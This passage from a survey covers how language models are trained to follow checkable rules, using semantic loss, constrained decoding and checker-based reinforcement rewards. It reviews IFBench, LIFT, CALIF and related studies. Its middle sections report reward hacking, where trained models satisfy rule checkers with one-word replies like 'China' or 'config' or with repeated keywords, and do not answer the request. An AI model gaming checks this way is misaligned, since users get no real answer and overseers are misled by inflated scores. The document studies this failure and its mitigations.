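For example, suppose a program has defined the variables x and y but not z. The correct next token is x, and a model gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. It has two parts: −log 0.6, or 0.51, for putting probability on the undefined name z, and −log 0.5, or 0.69, for splitting the rest evenly between x and y. Adding a semantic loss with weight λ would multiply the first part by 1 + λ and leave the second unchanged.

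Kim instead subtracts the semantic loss from the cross-entropy, so the model learns only to choose among allowed tokens. Wang and colleagues arrived at the same objective for rules that always hold. When the model generates text, constrained decoding, a form of hard enforcement, blocks the other tokens.

The argument for removing the penalty is that learning a rule uses some of a network's capacity. In one experiment, small networks had to choose among 12 permitted variable names out of 61, and the permitted set changed from case to case. Kim proved that the layer before the output needs at least 24 numbers to represent both the rule and the preferences among permitted names, but only 11 to represent the preferences alone. Networks trained without the rule term came within 0.0004 of the lowest possible loss with 11 numbers, while networks with standard training were still 0.05 above it with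 64. The standard networks also did worse when constrained decoding blocked their invalid choices, so learning the rule had interfered with learning the preferences.

In another experiment, the value of an arithmetic formula determined which group of names was allowed. A two-layer network learned this rule for formulas with two or three operations, but failed to identify the allowed group for much longer formulas, even though the training data included them. A rule that holds for easy inputs can thus fail for harder ones from the same familiar distribution.

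Kim's networks pass none of the four tests of generalization on their own, and were not designed to. Nothing in their training discourages forbidden tokens, so without the decoder their output could break the rule at any time. With the decoder, their output follows the rule on every input for which the program's check is correct, including inputs with new variable names and longer formulas. The experiments were small and artificial, and the approach needs a check fast enough to run before every token. A compiler can provide one for undefined variables, but for the claim that a daffodil is mortal, the rule has to be in the model's parameters or in a database consulted when the model answers.

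## Rules taught through automatically checked rewards

Many rules that people give a language model concern the whole response, such as "answer in under 200 words" or "use the word 'budget' three times". A short program can check these rules once the response is finished, and developers now commonly use the result as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, has a stage for rules about length, templates and keywords, with two to six rules per request. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage that also covers instructions that apply only under certain conditions.

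### From a check to a training signal

Training repeats four steps:

1. Take an ordinary request and add one or more rules to it.
2. Have the model write several responses, often between 5 and 16.
3. Run the checking program on each response. The reward is typically 1 for obeying a rule and 0 for breaking it, added up or averaged if there are several rules.
4. Adjust the model to make the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

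GRPO, a widely used algorithm for the last step, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses obey the rule, each of those 4 gets a weight of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

Any program that can check whether a response obeys the rule will work. The rule doesn't have to be translated into arithmetic or circuits, because no gradient passes through it. The method is closely related to the semantic loss. If P is the probability that a sampled response obeys the rule, the average reward is P and the semantic loss is −log P. For a single request, both move the model's parameters in the same direction, but the gradient of the semantic loss is 1/P times as large.

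This matters most for rules that the model rarely obeys. At P = 0.01, the gradient of the semantic loss is 100 times as large as that of the plain reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation increases the reward's gradient only about 10 times. In a group of 16 sampled responses, all 16 will break such a rule 85% of the time. Their rewards are then equal, so the model learns nothing from that request.

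An automatically checked reward, like a soft penalty, can't guarantee that a model will follow the rule after training. It also gives full credit for any way of satisfying the rule, including unintended ones.

### Rule types missing from training

IFEval, a popular benchmark, contains 25 types of checkable rule, and many models score above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to those types. They wrote 29 new types for training (IFTrain) and 58 others for a new test, IFBench, which adds the rules to requests from real chat logs. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

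They then trained Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the rule types from IFEval and IFTrain:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types used in training) | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench (types not used in training) | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench rules about words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench rules about sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench rules about format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
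| IFBench rules about counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |

This is a stricter test than most in this literature, but some of the test rules are very close to training rules. One rule, which requires a keyword at a particular word position in a particular sentence, appears in both training and testing. Another test rule requires ten palindromes, where a training rule required one. A third limits how often a word may appear, which is similar to a training rule that banned repeated words. Other test rules, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, have no obvious counterpart in training. Pyatkin and colleagues report scores by category, not by similarity to the training rules, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point gain came from test rules that closely resemble training rules.

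Two further experiments show that transfer has limits. One kept the same rule types but changed the numbers, for example by training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently did worse than models trained on the same range as the test. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as those trained on the test range, or better.

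The other experiment left out one category of rule at a time. Removing the rules about length or keywords lowered the IFEval score the most, while removing those about capital letters or format made almost no difference. But the original model already obeyed 83% of the capital-letter rules and 94% of the format rules, so it had little left to learn about either from the other categories.

### Full marks for one word

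A response can obey every rule without answering the request. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and compared it with the same model trained on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, whose reward also covers content. They tested both on IFEval, IFBench, their own LIFT-Bench and two less similar benchmarks: AdvancedIF, which uses criteria written by experts, and ComplexBench, which combines requirements through conditions and sequences.

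| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

The model trained on IFTrain improved most where the rules resembled its training rules. It got slightly worse on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, though the declines are small enough that chance could explain them. The responses are stronger evidence that something went wrong. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, while the median response to validation requests had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more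 than four times, the model wrote only "China" and received the maximum reward.

Short answers obey the rules more often because many rules apply to every word or sentence, so each extra one is another chance to break them. If each sentence independently has a 98% chance of obeying a rule, a 30-sentence response obeys it throughout 55% of the time, and a two-sentence response 96% of the time. A one-word response can't break a rule against repeating words. This resembles vacuous satisfaction, because the response contains almost nothing the rule could apply to.

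A minimum length blocks this route but allows another. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a request about the best price for flowers required an answer of at least 972 words that included several unrelated keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords over and over.

These failures also cast doubt on the IFBench gains, since the benchmark's checkers, like the reward, don't assess content. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured both IFBench scores and answer quality with five model setups. On average, training on checkable rules raised the IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9, but a language model judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The rating fell by 2.05 points for responses that went from breaking the rules to obeying them, and by 1.26 points where the original model had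 already obeyed them. In one case of the second kind, the original model explained a piece of code in three sentences, and the trained model replied "config".

### Rewarding the answer as well

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward omits. For a request x, rules c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The checker supplies the first term on the right, which concerns whether the response obeys the rules. The reward ignores the second term, which concerns whether the response is a plausible answer to the request alone. The third term doesn't depend on the response.

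One common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality rating, Qwen3-1.7B's instruction-following score on IFBench rose only from 22.2 before training to 23.0. Rewarding the second term directly also failed, because the model produced long, repetitive text that was easy to predict.

Their own method, CALIF, rewards plausibility only within limits. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the rules and once without them. The two answers' average log-probabilities per token, given the request alone, set the lower and upper limits. A response that obeys at least one rule gets a small bonus if it falls between the limits, and any response above the upper limit gets no reward. The average quality rating stayed at about its original level, 4.6, while the IFBench score rose to 34.6, which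 is less than half the gain from the checkers alone.

Pyatkin and colleagues faced a similar trade-off. Their training lowered Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. When they added a reward for responses that a separate model rated highly, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was 30, compared with 44.6 when the reward came from the checkers alone.

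LIFT-Train, by contrast, makes content part of the rules. Each task asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and sets requirements for individual sections. A section on the history of the ice hockey world championships might have to describe the first official tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Programs check the wording, and a language model judges the content. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward.

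The median response length stayed at or above 389 words throughout training, and no response under 30 words earned a high reward. Responses also didn't degenerate when Goldstein and colleagues removed the outlines and used requests in the style of IFEval. But the topics still differed from IFTrain's, and a request for a document calls for a longer answer, so the reward may not fully explain these results.

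The reward is also less strict than Goldstein and colleagues suggest. They write that a response which meets only the formatting rules scores close to zero, but their formula counts the wording rules in the 90%, so such a response could still score 0.55 if half the requirements there concern wording. The judge is also lenient, accepting 45 of 78 passages that human annotators had rejected.

LIFT-Bench uses the same judge and scoring formula as the training reward, so the large gain there partly reflects learning to satisfy that judge. On the other four benchmarks, gains were about one point or less, so LIFT-Train avoided the damage but produced little transfer.

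Rewards based on content can transfer better than this. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 examples with expert-written criteria. All the training examples were single requests, but the model's score for remembering earlier instructions on a separate benchmark of long conversations rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. *VerIF* (2025) combines code checks with a language model judge. Removing the judge lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7 and the score on the broader CFBench from 72 to 59.

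### Rewards that follow the logic of a request

Averaging the rewards for individual rules treats every request as a list joined by "and". Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, build the reward from the logical structure that links the rules:

- For rules that must all hold, the reward is the average.
- For steps in a sequence, each earlier failure reduces the credit for later steps, by half in their example.
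- For "if-then-else" rules, only the branch that applies counts.

Structures can contain other structures, and the calculation works upwards from the individual rules. In the paper's example, a response had to begin with exactly "READY", then give bullet points, then summarize an article in Chinese. It failed the first step but completed the other two, so the sequence scored (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33. The article was about finance, and the response followed both rules for finance articles, so that pair scored 1. It broke a separate rule about commas, which scored 0. The total reward was the average of 0.33, 1 and 0, or 0.44. A plain average of the six rules that applied would have been 0.67.

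Under this treatment of "if-then", a branch that doesn't apply earns nothing, so the trained model gets no credit for vacuous satisfaction. It also can't change whether the condition holds, because GPT-4.1 judges that from the text supplied with the request. But if the condition concerns the response, the model could choose whichever branch is easier. One of the paper's sample instructions, for example, depends on whether the word "error" appears in the output.

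Ren and colleagues trained six models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. On three benchmarks they describe as out-of-domain, scores rose in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 8.7 points. They also tested how much the logical structure contributed, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | IFEval | CFBench | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 | 3.7 |
| Unstructured rules, plain average | 69.1 | 45.0 | 7.7 |
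| Structured rules, plain average | 67.6 | 42.0 | 10.7 |
| Structured rules, structured reward | 71.5 | 47.0 | 14.3 |

Training without any logical structure produced about three quarters of the IFEval gain. Models trained on structured requests with a plain average as the reward did worse on both instruction benchmarks than those trained on unstructured requests, presumably because the reward was sometimes wrong. The structure helped most on the puzzles. Ren and colleagues did not report this comparison for ComplexBench, which would have been a more informative test because it includes conditional and sequential requests.

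General response quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, rose slightly for both tested models, from 5.0 to 5.8 and from 26.7 to 30.3. This may be because 21 of the 44 rule types cover qualities such as style and meaning, which are checked by a trained model rather than a program.

### What each design can detect

These studies use "generalization" to mean different things. Testing on another benchmark may not involve new rule types, and a model that scores well on new rule types may still give poor answers.

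| Study | What is new in the test | How it measures the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues | Rule types, some close to training types | Judge's rating, plus AlpacaEval |
| Yoon and colleagues | The same rule types as Pyatkin and colleagues | Judge's rating of the same responses |
| Goldstein and colleagues, LIFT-Bench | Topics, with familiar rule types | Content requirements within the score |
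| Ren and colleagues | Benchmarks, with no rule types deliberately held out | Separate tests of general ability |

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) added rules to maths problems, whose answers can be checked more objectively. After training on IFTrain, a model with 8 billion parameters obeyed the rules in 43.1% of responses, up from 25.0%. The share that were both obedient and correct rose only from 9.4% to 14.8%. The model solved just 37.7% of the problems, so about 16% of responses would have been both if obedience and correctness were unrelated. The smaller rise therefore isn't necessarily a sign of cheating.

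In separate training runs, however, the same kind of training made models worse at maths. They increasingly began with an answer instead of working through the problem, and they solved fewer competition problems even with 32 attempts at each. Making them start with step-by-step reasoning recovered some of the loss, so they still had part of the ability.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested models on each IFEval request and nine variations of it, made by rephrasing the request, adding an unrelated rule, or changing the task or a number in the rule. GPT-5 obeyed the original rules 95.9% of the time, but obeyed the rules in all ten versions only 78.4% of the time. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%. If GPT-5's errors had been independent across versions, it would have obeyed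 the rules in all ten about 66% of the time, so its failures were concentrated in certain requests. The study compared finished models, which differ in much more than their training on rules, so its results don't show whether automatically checked rewards make a model more or less sensitive to wording.
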